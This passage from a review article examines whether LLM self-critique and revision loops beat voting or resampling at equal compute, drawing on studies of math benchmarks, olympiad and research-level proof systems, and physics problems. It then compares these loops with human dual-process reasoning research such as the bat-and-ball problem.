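Two 2025 studies favor revision in models with well over 7 billion parameters. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared independent chains with a sequence in which the model builds on its previous attempts, using five open models, the largest with at least 235 billion parameters. Both methods had the same token limit and ended in a vote. The sequence did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. With six attempts per method, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% on the 2025 AIME using the sequence and 30.0% using independent chains.

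The limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt probably accounts for much of that gap. An independent chain that exceeds the limit is cut off before it gives an answer, whereas a model working in sequence can finish an incomplete solution in its next attempt. The scores fit this explanation. With independent chains, Qwen3-235B did worse on the 2025 AIME than GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model that scored 46.7%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the advantage of working in sequence ranged from −0.5 to 4.1 points for the GPT-OSS and Kimi models. The sequential method also asks the model to improve its earlier reasoning without a separate critique.

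In *SETS*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a method closer to a critique loop. The model writes several solutions, then checks each one and corrects those it rejects, for up to a set number of rounds. A vote then decides among the results. Self-Refine, the special case with one solution, cannot use a large amount of computing because it stops when the critic approves the draft, while SETS can always start more solutions.

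The SETS paper plots accuracy against generated tokens on planning, reasoning, mathematics and coding problems. The models tested included Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Flash. SETS outperformed voting and Self-Refine, with gains of up to 10.9%.

This is the best evidence that self-critique can be worth the extra computing on capable models, but the curves probably make SETS look better than it is. For each amount of computing, Chen and colleagues plotted the best score from any combination of settings. SETS has two settings, the number of solutions and the number of rounds, so it had many more chances of a lucky score than voting, which has only one setting. A user would have to choose the settings without knowing the answers.

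### Dividing a budget between revising and resampling

*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, October 2026) shares several authors with *Refining Over Resampling* and adds a comparison that the earlier paper lacked, in which each method gets the same number of arithmetic operations per question. The new paper's own method, ARR, chooses as it runs whether to keep revising a solution or start a new one.

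ARR begins with four sampled solutions. In one call, the model checks a solution and returns a corrected version, or copies the solution exactly if it finds nothing to correct. There is no separate critique. The revision runs at temperature zero, and its prompt contains only the question and the current solution. The same input therefore always gives the same output. If F(y) is the revision of solution y, then

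F(y) = y

means that every further revision would also return y. The solution has reached a fixed point. ARR stops revising it, counts its answer as a vote and uses the remaining budget on a new sample. A fixed point does not mean that the answer is right, only that this prompt will never change it.

Copying a solution one token at a time would be slow, so ARR has the network check up to 32 tokens of the old solution in parallel. Copying a 512-token solution then takes 17 sequential runs of the network instead of 513.

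The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with a budget of 800 TFLOPs per question. The last two columns count changes over all questions and repeated runs.

| Method | TFLOPs used | Accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 781 | 84.6% | None | None |
| ARR | 789 | 84.6% | 663 | 357 |
| ARR with a separate critique | 793 | 83.1% | 244 | 258 |
| ARR without new samples | 381 | 81.5% | 300 | 234 |
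| Four solutions, each revised four times | 268 | 81.7% | 173 | 96 |

With equal computing, ARR and voting were equally accurate, although voting counted about 93 answers per question and ARR counted 15. ARR also needed 41% as many successive runs of the network as voting. In a smaller test on one processor, ARR took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for voting. With equal time, the two methods were again equally accurate, but voting used less than half as many operations as ARR.

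One problem shows how revision can reach the right answer when voting does not. The model had to identify the curve (x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10, which is an ellipse, but "circle" won the vote among samples by 34 to 27. In one of ARR's solutions, the model had correctly derived (x − 6)² + 4y² = 40 and identified an ellipse, then returned to the original form and answered "circle". The revision kept the derivation and replaced the ending, and "ellipse" won ARR's vote by 13 to 5. Since the overall scores were equal, voting must have done better on other problems.

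Even in ARR, new attempts contributed more than revisions. Revising the first four solutions added at most 2.5 points, while replacing finished solutions with new samples added 3.0 to 6.0.

On other question sets, voting often did better than revision with the same amount of computing. It led by up to 7.3 points on OlympiadBench and the 2025 AIME, and by up to 20.4 on LiveBench, which includes logic puzzles and spatial reasoning. ARR's lead over voting had a correlation of 0.76 with net repair, the share of revisions that fix a wrong answer minus the share that spoil a right one. When net repair was above 0.25%, ARR was 1.3 points better on average, and when it was negative, voting was 8.7 points better. Someone with a small set of questions and known answers could measure net repair before choosing between the two methods.

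Two of ARR's largest wins over voting, by 7.0 and 14.5 points, came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Both were with Gemma 4, a small Google model. Only 37% to 41% of its sampled solutions ended with an answer in the required format, compared with 98% to 100% after revision. This makes it more plausible that formatting also contributed to the 58.0% in *Refining Over Resampling*.

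The evidence on separate critiques is mixed. Adding one lowered the score on MATH-500 by 1.5 points and made no clear difference on the other sets. Across five other models, the version with a critique scored 1.7 points higher than ARR on average, but the two were practically equal once Bilal and colleagues left out the Gemma 4 cases and a small Qwen model that revised badly. In these experiments, whether the model wrote a critique mattered much less than whether it started new attempts.

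The paper also tested a method that keeps revising four solutions until the budget runs out. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew, which seems to contradict Sharma and Chopra. One difference is that this method counted only the last version of each solution in its vote, whereas Sharma and Chopra counted every version. In their method, a correct answer can still win even if a later revision replaces it with a wrong one, as it could when Snell and colleagues chose from the whole sequence.

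### Frontier models and answers that cannot be put to a vote

None of these tests used a frontier model from 2026. Mirzaei tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, and Bilal and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion with their reasoning modes turned off. Models have become better critics since *SETS*, but their first attempts have also improved, so it is hard to say whether the loop now compares better or worse with single passes. Aletheia outperformed parallel reasoning, but that comparison did not hold Aletheia's computing fixed, so it does not settle the question.

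The tests also used untrained critics. In Critique-RL, a system with a trained critic beat a vote that used more model calls, and Mirzaei cites another study in which a model of about 7B parameters, trained to check its own answers, beat voting. A critic may need training before it helps more than spending the same tokens on extra single passes.

There is a larger gap in the evidence on essays, summaries and other work that cannot be put to a vote. Mathematics suits an equal-compute comparison because answers can be voted on, but voting is also the strongest alternative to a critique loop. Self-Refine gained most on writing tasks, where voting is not possible. In a proper test of such tasks, a judge would choose the best of several independent drafts, with the drafts and the judge together using as many tokens as the loop. People who did not know which was which would then compare that draft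 with the loop's revision. Because the judge would use some of the tokens and could choose wrongly, a loop might win on these tasks even if it loses on mathematics.

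## What critique loops have achieved on proofs and research problems

Voting does not work for proofs either. Ten chains of thought written to prove a theorem all end with that theorem, whether or not their arguments are sound. Correct proofs can also have little in common. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) compares two proofs for a geometry problem, a geometric one by a human and one by GPT-5 that uses complex numbers. A system that writes many proofs therefore needs some way to evaluate them, if only to choose among them.

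Starting again is also an inefficient way to fix a long argument, because a single flaw can invalidate it. If each step is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, a 50-step proof is right about 36% of the time and a 200-step proof less than 2% of the time. Each new attempt has the same odds, whereas if step 31 of the 50-step proof is found to be wrong, a model can revise it and keep the other 49. This works only if the error is local, since there may be little worth keeping if the whole proof depends on step 31.

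A referee's report can show the reviser which step to mend, much as naming the first faulty move helped GPT-4 in Blocksworld.

### Olympiad proofs with a solver and a verifier

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets high-school students six problems that require full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one model as both solver and verifier, without web search, code or other tools. Their procedure has six steps:

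1. The solver writes a solution. Its prompt demands rigor and tells it to present partial results if it cannot find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. The verifier checks every step and writes a report of the problems it finds.
4. The model may review this report and delete mistaken objections.
5. The model revises the solution, and the procedure returns to step 3. If it disagrees with an objection, it can reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
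6. The system accepts the solution if it passes verification five times, or rejects it if serious faults persist.

The verifier sorts faults into critical errors, which break the logic, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. It must not repair anything. After a critical error, it skips the steps that depend on the error and checks the rest. After a gap, it assumes the conclusion is true and keeps checking, so that the gap doesn't stop it from finding later errors.

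Requiring a proof to pass five checks makes verification much stricter. If the verifier misses a certain error 30% of the time and the checks are independent, the error gets through all five only about 0.2% of the time. But a sound proof that triggers a false alarm 10% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time. The checks are probably not independent, since the same model may miss the same error each time. Huang and Yang observed that the verifier seldom missed critical errors and sometimes flagged trivial gaps, but they did not measure how often it did either.

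With the loop, each of three models solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. For comparison, the evaluation project MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick the most promising, which people then graded:

| Model | Score with the best of 32 | Problems solved with the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 |

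The gap is large, but the two columns don't measure quite the same thing. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" to obtain a correct solution but don't give the number, so the loop may have used more or less computing than 32 attempts. In their first experiments, they also gave Gemini hints for two problems, such as suggesting induction. Gemini later solved both without hints, but used more computing to do so.

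Some of the improvement may come from extra thinking time. Gemini could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call and nearly always used them all in step 1. Step 2 gave it up to 32,768 more, and Huang and Yang saw the solutions improve noticeably then, before the verifier read them. A token limit may have exaggerated the benefit of revision in Sharma and Chopra's experiments for a similar reason.

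MathArena provided better evidence by running the published code on a university competition held after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it 3rd and 92nd among 434 human contestants. Because outsiders ran the test on new problems, neither selection by the developers nor earlier exposure to the problems explains the result. However, the test did not compare the loop with another method that uses as much compute, only with the model on its own.

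A gold-medal score may not require this kind of critique loop. Liu recounts that OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the same number of IMO problems that year with their own systems. DeepMind relied on Deep Think's parallel reasoning.

### Rethlas and its referee

Research problems are harder to test because the answer may be unknown. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) present Rethlas, which they developed for such problems. Its generator works like an author and its verifier like a referee.

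The generator writes a "blueprint", a document of lemmas with proofs that ends with the theorem in its original wording. It keeps its context between rounds, including partial progress and dead ends. A verifier with a fresh context checks each submission, using only the blueprint and its references. The verifier lists critical errors and gaps and suggests repairs. Rethlas accepts a proof only when the verifier finds no errors or gaps.

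Le Duc and Liberti instead start a new prover in every round and give it only the problem, the previous proof and the verifier's objections, because they suspect that a longer history would discourage new ideas. It is unclear which arrangement works better.

Liu, who helped develop Rethlas, compares it with the same or closely related models used alone through their web interfaces:

| Problem | Model alone | Rethlas |
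|---|---|---|
| Conjugacy in algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | GPT-5.5: proof in 44 minutes |
| Roots of certain matroid polynomials | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: unfinished after two prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in 4 hours 59 minutes |
| Manin constant conjecture | GPT-6 Astra: needed many rounds of human guidance | GPT-6 Astra, with OSVerify as the verifier: correct proof without human help |
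| Tangent classes of matroids | GPT-5.5 Pro: no progress | Three drafts, none accepted |

A matroid is an abstract structure that generalizes the idea of independent vectors. The counterexample disproved a 2017 conjecture about polynomials attached to matroids.

In two of the successful cases, the model used alone was a more powerful version than the one in Rethlas, which makes the comparison more impressive. But the developers chose these few cases, and Liu doesn't report how much computing the web versions used. Liu also describes the notes as biased and limited to one perspective.

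The 44-minute proof had a flaw that the verifier missed. Rethlas must quote every outside theorem in full, but the theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book that it could not download. It cited a survey instead, where the stated theorem does not include a claim that the proof requires. The verifier is supposed to check whether cited results apply, but it accepted the proof, so a proof that passes the "no gaps" rule can still have gaps that the verifier did not find. The missing claim is true and appears in the book, so Ju and colleagues count the proof as otherwise correct.

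The answer to another problem is better supported. In 2014, the mathematician D. D. Anderson asked whether one property of certain algebraic rings always implies another. Rethlas found a counterexample in about 45 minutes. A second system, Archon, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The translation took about 80 hours of running time and 19,000 lines of code. Archon had to fill in arguments that the written proof and its sources left out, including some that Ju and colleagues consider nontrivial.

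The critique loop's contribution to this result is harder to judge. Rethlas found the obscure theorem that was key to the proof with Matlas, a search engine for mathematical statements. In Ju and colleagues' step-by-step account, the generator tried several plans, abandoned two, and built a new one around that theorem. The verifier appears only at the end, when it accepts the finished proof. Their account of the algebraic groups problem is similar. These cases are evidence that the system as a whole works, but the results may owe more to search, planning and memory than to revision after criticism.

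### Why one loop may not be enough

All three Rethlas runs failed on the problem of defining a "tangent class" for every matroid, including those that do not come from a geometric object. A mathematician had recently solved it but delayed publishing so that the developers could test their systems. Liu reports that Rethlas confused closely related concepts, such as general matroids and those with a geometric counterpart. The verifier correctly rejected the drafts.

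Liu gives several reasons why a single loop struggles with such problems. The generator pursues one hypothesis at a time, whereas a mathematician collects small results and changes strategy as they accumulate. The developers cannot simply add more agents, because several agents cannot safely edit the same document. The generator must also reread the entire draft in every round, even when it needs only the statement of a lemma.

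The developers therefore built Danus, in which several generators work on small claims. A fresh verifier checks each claim before it enters a collection of proved facts that other generators can use. In effect, Danus runs many short critique loops instead of one long one. With seven generators, it solved the tangent class problem in about five days. It proved 3,157 facts, and the final argument needed 499 of them. Danus almost certainly used far more computing than Rethlas, so its success doesn't show that dividing the problem was enough.

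The simple mode of QED, another proof-writing system, is an ordinary critique loop and had a similar limit. *QED* reports that this mode failed on two probability problems because the prover kept changing its strategy before working out the difficult steps. GPT-5.5 Pro also failed on both problems in five single-query attempts at each.

QED solved both problems in a mode that separates planning from proving. A planner first breaks the theorem into precise intermediate claims. When the verifier rejects a proof, another agent decides whether to fix the proof, change the plan or start over with a new plan. An ordinary critique can identify a wrong step without indicating whether the approach is worth saving.

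The successful runs cost about $1,000 and $200, presumably much more than the single queries. QED's simple loop also failed, so critique and revision alone were evidently not enough to solve these problems. However, nobody has tested whether $1,000 worth of independent attempts would have solved them.

### How often an accepted proof is right

A system that writes proofs is useful to mathematicians only if they don't have to sort through many wrong ones. QED's developers tested it on 18 research projects proposed by seven experts or expert groups, and it solved five. When GPT-5.5 was the verifier, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs. The experts reviewed those 17 and found none wrong.

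QED has a much better record than Aletheia had in its trial on 700 Erdős problems, where most of the answers its verifier passed were flawed. QED's verifier has more specific instructions. It first compares the theorem in the proof word by word with the original problem, because models sometimes prove an easier statement. It also looks up each citation before checking the argument step by step.

Seventeen proofs are too few to establish that the verifier is nearly perfect. If 16% of the proofs it accepts were wrong, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 17 were correct. The uncertainty is probably greater than this, since many of the accepted proofs seem to come from the same project. The result also measures only precision, because *QED* does not report how many of the 197 rejected candidates were correct.

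On one project, QED, running on Claude Opus 4.6, produced a solution that its verifier accepted in the first round. QED's experts saw that the solution covered only a degenerate case because they had made the problem's conditions too weak. The verifier could not have caught this because it checked the proof against the problem as stated, not as the experts had meant it. After the experts strengthened the conditions, QED revised its solution to satisfy them.

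Le Duc and Liberti had less success with a similar procedure. Their loop used GPT-5 as both prover and verifier, with up to 15 rounds and two verifiers in succession. It solved five of the 2025 IMO problems after three to nine rounds, which suggests that long proofs can benefit from more revision than the writing tasks in Self-Refine. It also produced 17 proofs and three refutations from a list of 66 conjectures in number theory.

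Experts have since found errors in some of the number theory arguments that Le Duc and Liberti believed to be correct. Their paper now opens with a warning not to accept any of its proofs until the checking is complete. One refutation was formally correct but of little interest, because it relied on an isolated exception and left the main question open. The contrast with QED may be due to better checking instructions, a newer model or different problems, and these studies can't separate those explanations.

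### Three hundred theorems from published papers

A fixed set of problems avoids some of the selection in these case studies. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 theorems and lemmas from recent papers in theoretical computer science. The model receives the necessary definitions and earlier results and must write a proof. An automatic grader compares the proof with the published one, and its verdicts agree with those of human experts more than 90% of the time.

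The researchers, most of them at Google, tested several models and their own system, Colosseum. It tries several strategies, divides the theorem into smaller problems, then assembles and revises a proof:

| System | Proofs graded correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 52% |
| Colosseum with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% |
| Colosseum with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro | 68% |
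| Colosseum, choosing between its two proofs | 71.0% |

Colosseum greatly improved Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only to about the level of Deep Think. Paparas and colleagues do not report how much compute it used, and they do not test it without revision, so the gain could come mainly from exploring more strategies.

The last row gives clearer evidence for critique. Each of the two Gemini models wrote one proof per theorem, and the second model wrote eight critiques of the first model's proof. The system submitted the first model's proof if more than half of the critiques judged it correct, and the second model's proof otherwise. This scored 16 points higher than the better of the two runs, without any further revision.

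The published totals imply that exactly one of the two proofs was correct for 107 theorems, and that the system chose the correct one 103 times. Nearly all the other cutoffs also gave scores between 68.3% and 71.0%, so the exact cutoff mattered little. Critique can therefore select a good proof from several attempts, as voting does for numerical answers. However, GPT-5.6 Pro did almost as well alone, so a stronger model may offer much of the same benefit.

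### Physics problems with a critic that knows the solution

Unlike these studies, *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues, 2026) varied how the critic gave its feedback. It used a system called SCALAR, in which an "actor" attempts a problem, a critic responds and a judge scores each version out of 100. The problems were three graduate textbook exercises, two in quantum field theory and one in string theory.

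The critic used one of five styles:

- adversarial, which aggressively challenged the actor's claims
- strict, which pointed out errors precisely
- pedagogical, which asked guiding questions
- lenient, which made gentle suggestions and accepted partial progress
- default, with no instructions about style

The researchers tested three pairs of actor and critic, with 900 runs for each pair. The table shows how often the actor produced a solution that met the standard for a pass at some point in the run, according to the same judge model:

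| Actor and critic | Field theory: propagator | Field theory: particle decay | String theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, with DeepSeek-R1 70B | 69.0% | 54.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, with itself | 64.7% | 90.7% | 41.7% |

All three actors improved on their first attempts. DeepSeek-R1 70B's average score rose from 67.3 to 80.7, and the smaller DeepSeek model gained almost as much.

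The critic's style clearly affected only Haiku's average scores, which were higher with pedagogical, lenient or default feedback than with strict or adversarial feedback, but it had no statistically significant effect on how often Haiku solved the problem. For the DeepSeek models, the differences between styles could easily be due to chance. Harsh criticism was not reliably the best choice for any pair.

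These gains are larger than an ordinary critique loop would achieve, because the critic had the reference solution. It was told not to reveal the answer, but it could still steer the actor toward it. The judge also had the solution and normally ended the run as soon as the actor passed. Huang, Chen and colleagues had criticized this use of the answer key in earlier work. Niarchos and colleagues acknowledge that SCALAR is closer to tutoring than to research on an open problem.

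Even with this help, every actor failed most of its runs on the string theory problem. The larger and smaller DeepSeek models both tended to stop improving at a score of about 63. A better critic might not have helped much, since this one already had the solution. The pass rates also depend heavily on the judge. On the string theory problem, the judge used for the table passed 30.9% of Haiku's runs, while Claude Sonnet, as judge, passed about 1%.

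## Does the loop resemble System 2 thinking?

Proof-writing systems borrow roles such as author and referee from groups of people, but a critique loop can also be compared to one person reconsidering a first thought. *Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes careful, step-by-step criticism by a language model as "System 2", psychologists' term for slow and deliberate thinking. Research on people might help predict when a critique loop will work if the likeness is close, but the label gives no reason to expect a loop to be reliable if it is only a metaphor.

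### Fast and slow thinking in people

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the terms System 1 and System 2 with *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In an extract published by Scientific American as *Of 2 Minds*, he describes System 1 as operating automatically and quickly, with little or no effort, and System 2 as directing attention to effortful mental work, such as complex computations. Seeing that a woman in a picture is angry uses System 1, and multiplying 17 by 24 uses System 2. People's pupils dilate during the multiplication and contract when they find the answer or give up.

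Kahneman took the labels "System 1" and "System 2" from Keith Stanovich and Richard West, but Stanovich has since stopped using them. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) object that "System 1" suggests a single system, when the term covers many different processes, including emotional responses and habits practiced until they are automatic. They use the terms "Type 1 processing" and "Type 2 processing" instead.

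They also distinguish the features that define each type from those that often accompany it. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning they run whenever something triggers them and place little demand on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. Type 2 processing needs working memory and makes hypothetical thinking possible. Thinking hypothetically requires keeping a supposition separate from beliefs about the real world, an ability Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling.

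The definitions of Type 1 and Type 2 processing don't include speed or accuracy. Type 2 processing is usually slower and often more accurate, but it can be hasty or biased, and Type 1 processing can produce right answers.

### The bat-and-ball problem

The best-known example of a tempting wrong answer comes from a short test in Frederick (2005), *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat's price is exactly one dollar higher than the ball's. The question is what the ball cost.

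Most people think of 10 cents first. Kahneman and Frederick explain, in a passage quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, that $1.10 separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents. But a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. If b is the price of the ball in dollars, then

b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10

and b is 0.05, or 5 cents.

Many people who answer correctly seem to consider the wrong answer first. Frederick sometimes found 10 crossed out next to 5 in the margin, but never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also did much better on a problem with the same algebra but no intuitive answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana cost 13 cents more than the bagel.

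The test has three problems of this kind. Frederick gave it to 3,428 people, most of them university students. A third got every problem wrong and 17% got all three right. The problems also require some skill with numbers, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that someone failed to check.

Evans and Stanovich explain such results with a "default-interventionist" theory, in which Type 1 processing quickly supplies a default answer and Type 2 processing may then intervene. Other psychologists hold that both types run in parallel and compete. Evans and Stanovich reply that if they did, the fast process would have to wait for the slow one, and that working memory is too limited for people to reflect on everything they do.

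The more confident people feel in their first answer, the less time they spend rethinking it and the less likely they are to change it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

### Where the likeness holds

A critique loop closely follows the default-interventionist sequence. The draft is the default answer, the critic monitors it, and the reviser may override it. Evans and Stanovich note that a person must both override a wrong intuition and replace it with effective reasoning, much as a loop must both detect an error and fix it. On the bat-and-ball problem, nearly everyone who avoids the intuitive answer of 10 cents gives the correct answer of 5. In language models, detecting an error leads to a correct answer less reliably. PaLM 2 left most of its wrong answers wrong even when it restarted at exactly the right step.

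The loop differs from System 2 thinking in what triggers it. People tend to reflect when a problem is hard or new and they care about the answer, while in a loop, a program calls the critic however convincing the draft is. This can force a check that a confident person would skip, but it doesn't ensure that the check is careful. In Self-Refine, ChatGPT approved almost all of its math solutions.

A loop is also serial and takes extra work, like Type 2 thinking, but these resemblances are weaker. A chain of thought and a direct answer of more than one token are serial too. A model also does not have to ration its attention as a person does. Its context can hold a long draft word for word, which human working memory cannot, and a developer who can pay for the computing can run many critics at once.

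Hypothetical thinking is a more interesting comparison because a critic can treat the draft's answer as a supposition. For example, it can assume that the ball costs 10 cents and find that the total is then $1.20. The critic examines the draft instead of continuing it. However, a model can also write "suppose the ball costs 10 cents" and test the idea within a chain of thought. A separate prompt also doesn't guarantee that the supposition won't influence the model's judgment. In *CRITICBENCH*, existing answers seemed to mislead GPT-4 even though its task was to question them.

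### Why people also call chain of thought System 2

In an ordinary chain of thought, a model reasons before it gives an answer, so there may be no default to override. Frederick describes a similar case in people. Nobody has an intuitive answer for the square root of 19,163, so a person has to carry out a procedure to get 138.43. Carrying out that procedure is still System 2 thinking, although it doesn't correct an earlier answer.

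The label "System 2" is reasonable for both chain-of-thought reasoning and critique loops. A chain of thought resembles working out an answer when none comes to mind, while a critique loop resembles reconsidering an answer that came to mind first. Zheng and colleagues associate System 2 with the step-by-step analysis in a chain of thought, and want critics to use that kind of analysis.

Reasoning models often work out an answer and then check it in the same text. Kang and colleagues found that these checks usually confirm the first answer, so a model may rarely override that answer, even in a long chain with many checks.

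Writing more text is not enough to make the process resemble reflection. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 answered first and then wrote an explanation that supported its answer. People also justify answers they have already chosen. In the Wason selection task, only about 10% of people correctly choose which cards to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers. Many pick the cards that the rule mentions, apparently by intuition, and then justify the choice in terms of logic.

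### Quick critiques and step-by-step critiques

Zheng and colleagues apply the distinction between System 1 and System 2 to criticism. In their view, a critic that reads a solution and immediately names an error is using something like System 1. In their method, the critic instead labels each step correct or incorrect, and the reviser starts again from the first faulty step.

They trained Llama 3 70B on critiques written first by GPT-4 Turbo and then mostly by the trained model. They selected critiques without human graders by comparing the outcomes with an answer key. They kept a critique of a wrong solution only if it reported an error and the revision reached the right answer, and a critique of a right solution only if it found no errors.

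The table shows results on GSM8K, MATH-500, AGIEval (standardized exam questions), and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning). The model in the first row trained on GSM8K problems, and the others trained on MATH problems.

| Questions | Before training | After training, no loop | With the loop | Vote over 96 answers | Vote after the critic removes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
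| GSM8K | 89.6% | 91.7% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| MATH-500 | 50.4% | 57.6% | 57.8% | 64.6% | 66.6% |
| AGIEval | 56.6% | 59.8% | 63.7% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| StrategyQA | 76.2% | 78.0% | 80.1% | 78.3% | 79.7% |

Training on critiques improved the model's first answers on all four benchmarks. On MATH-500, this training accounted for nearly all of the gain, and the loop added only one correct answer out of 500. The loop helped more on AGIEval and StrategyQA, where it also beat the vote. These comparisons don't control for compute, since the loop could revise a solution up to eight times and restart from the original up to eight times.

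The results show that a model can learn to criticize step by step and benefit from it. They give less support to the distinction between System 1 and System 2 critics, because the main results don't include a critic that gives quick overall verdicts and had the same amount of training. Bohnet and colleagues' Blocksworld experiment is better evidence that a checking procedure matters, because the gain almost disappeared when they removed the instructions.

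The distinction also differs from Evans and Stanovich's. They regard careful and casual reasoning as two ends of a range within Type 2 processing, so a hasty critique might be poor Type 2 thinking rather than Type 1. To call it Type 1, one would have to show that it is autonomous, and its length or quality cannot show that.

### Is every step the same process?

One objection is that a language model drafts, criticizes and revises by the same process, predicting the next token.

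Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, so a single theory can cover them. Evans and Stanovich accept that both can be described in terms of rules but deny that this shows a single mechanism, because two different mechanisms can both follow rules. Similarly, a language model produces both drafts and critiques by next-token prediction, but it might still use different internal computations for each.

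This reply only keeps the possibility open. Evans and Stanovich defend their theory with evidence that the two types of processing differ in people, and anyone who claims a similar division in a model needs the same kind of evidence.

A critique can also be as automatic as a draft. Evans and Stanovich classify a rule as Type 1 if people have practiced it until it is automatic, even if learning it took effort. Training may have a similar effect on a model. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 often wrote "wait" where there was no error, which looks more like a habit than a response to a problem.

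Default and intervention may not require two types of process. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, argues that their theory looks much like the single-process account they oppose. If that is right, a loop that uses one process throughout could still match the human sequence well, but the match would not be evidence about whether System 2 is a separate kind of thinking.

### The dispute over two types

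The division between System 1 and System 2 is itself controversial. In 2009, Keren and Schul argued that two-system theories lack conceptual clarity and rest on questionable methods and insufficient evidence. One of their complaints was that the features attributed to each system do not always occur together.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) similarly argue that the usual division of mental processes into two types lacks empirical support and contradicts established findings. In that division, one type is intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, and the other has the opposite features.

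Evans, Stanovich and three other psychologists replied that dual-process theory needs only one feature to separate the two types of processing, and that current theorists have already rejected the long lists of features. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature unrelated to any others would produce no predictions. They also quoted passages in which the same psychologists describe Type 1 processing as fast and Type 2 as slow. Evans and Stanovich do expect some features to occur together, but only under particular conditions. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2022), De Neys criticized basic assumptions of dual-process theories as poorly conceived, although he had signed the 2018 reply defending the theories.

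Neither side of this dispute gives a reason to trust a critique loop because it takes longer. Even defenders of dual-process theory don't think that slow thinking guarantees a right answer, and their critics doubt that the features attributed to System 2 are related at all. This matters because the comparison with System 2 encourages people to infer that a slow, serial loop is also careful and accurate.

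### Rejecting one's own arguments

Kahneman observes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that people spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by showing people their own arguments under someone else's name.

In the first experiment, 237 people answered five logic problems and gave a reason for each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers told participants they had given a different answer from their real one, and presented their real answer and argument as another person's.

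About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed a switch. Among the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for invalid answers and 41% for valid ones, so they were more critical and also somewhat able to tell good arguments from bad.

In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change it. On the problem that the researchers would later switch, people changed 13% of their valid answers and 17% of their invalid ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy went from 63% to 57%, so writing an argument did not help people correct themselves. When those who missed the switch later evaluated the same arguments, now presented as someone else's, they rejected 69% of the invalid ones and 43% of the valid ones. Seeing the problem again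 is unlikely to explain the improvement, since a second look had not helped when people were defending their own answers.

The results are weaker as evidence of self-correction. After the switch, everyone had to choose between a valid answer and an invalid one, because the researchers attributed the valid answer to people who had been wrong. Choosing at random would have made about half of them right, and 62% ended up right in the first experiment and 64% in the second.

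The extra criticism also caused many right answers to be lost. In the terms used for critique loops, the first experiment had a repair rate of 66% (the share of wrong answers corrected) but a retention rate of only 59% (the share of right answers kept). At these rates, a group that started with 80% right answers would fall to about 60%.

The experiment also excluded everyone who noticed the switch, and those people had answered correctly more often. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* notes that some of the remaining participants may not have been paying attention to the problems or to their own answers.

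### Authorship or disagreement

The switch made participants believe both that someone else had written the argument and that they themselves had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues think the disagreement is important, because people examine an argument more carefully when they don't accept its conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) offer some support for this. When researchers attributed equally strong arguments to trusted or distrusted sources, the source did not seem to affect how people judged the arguments.

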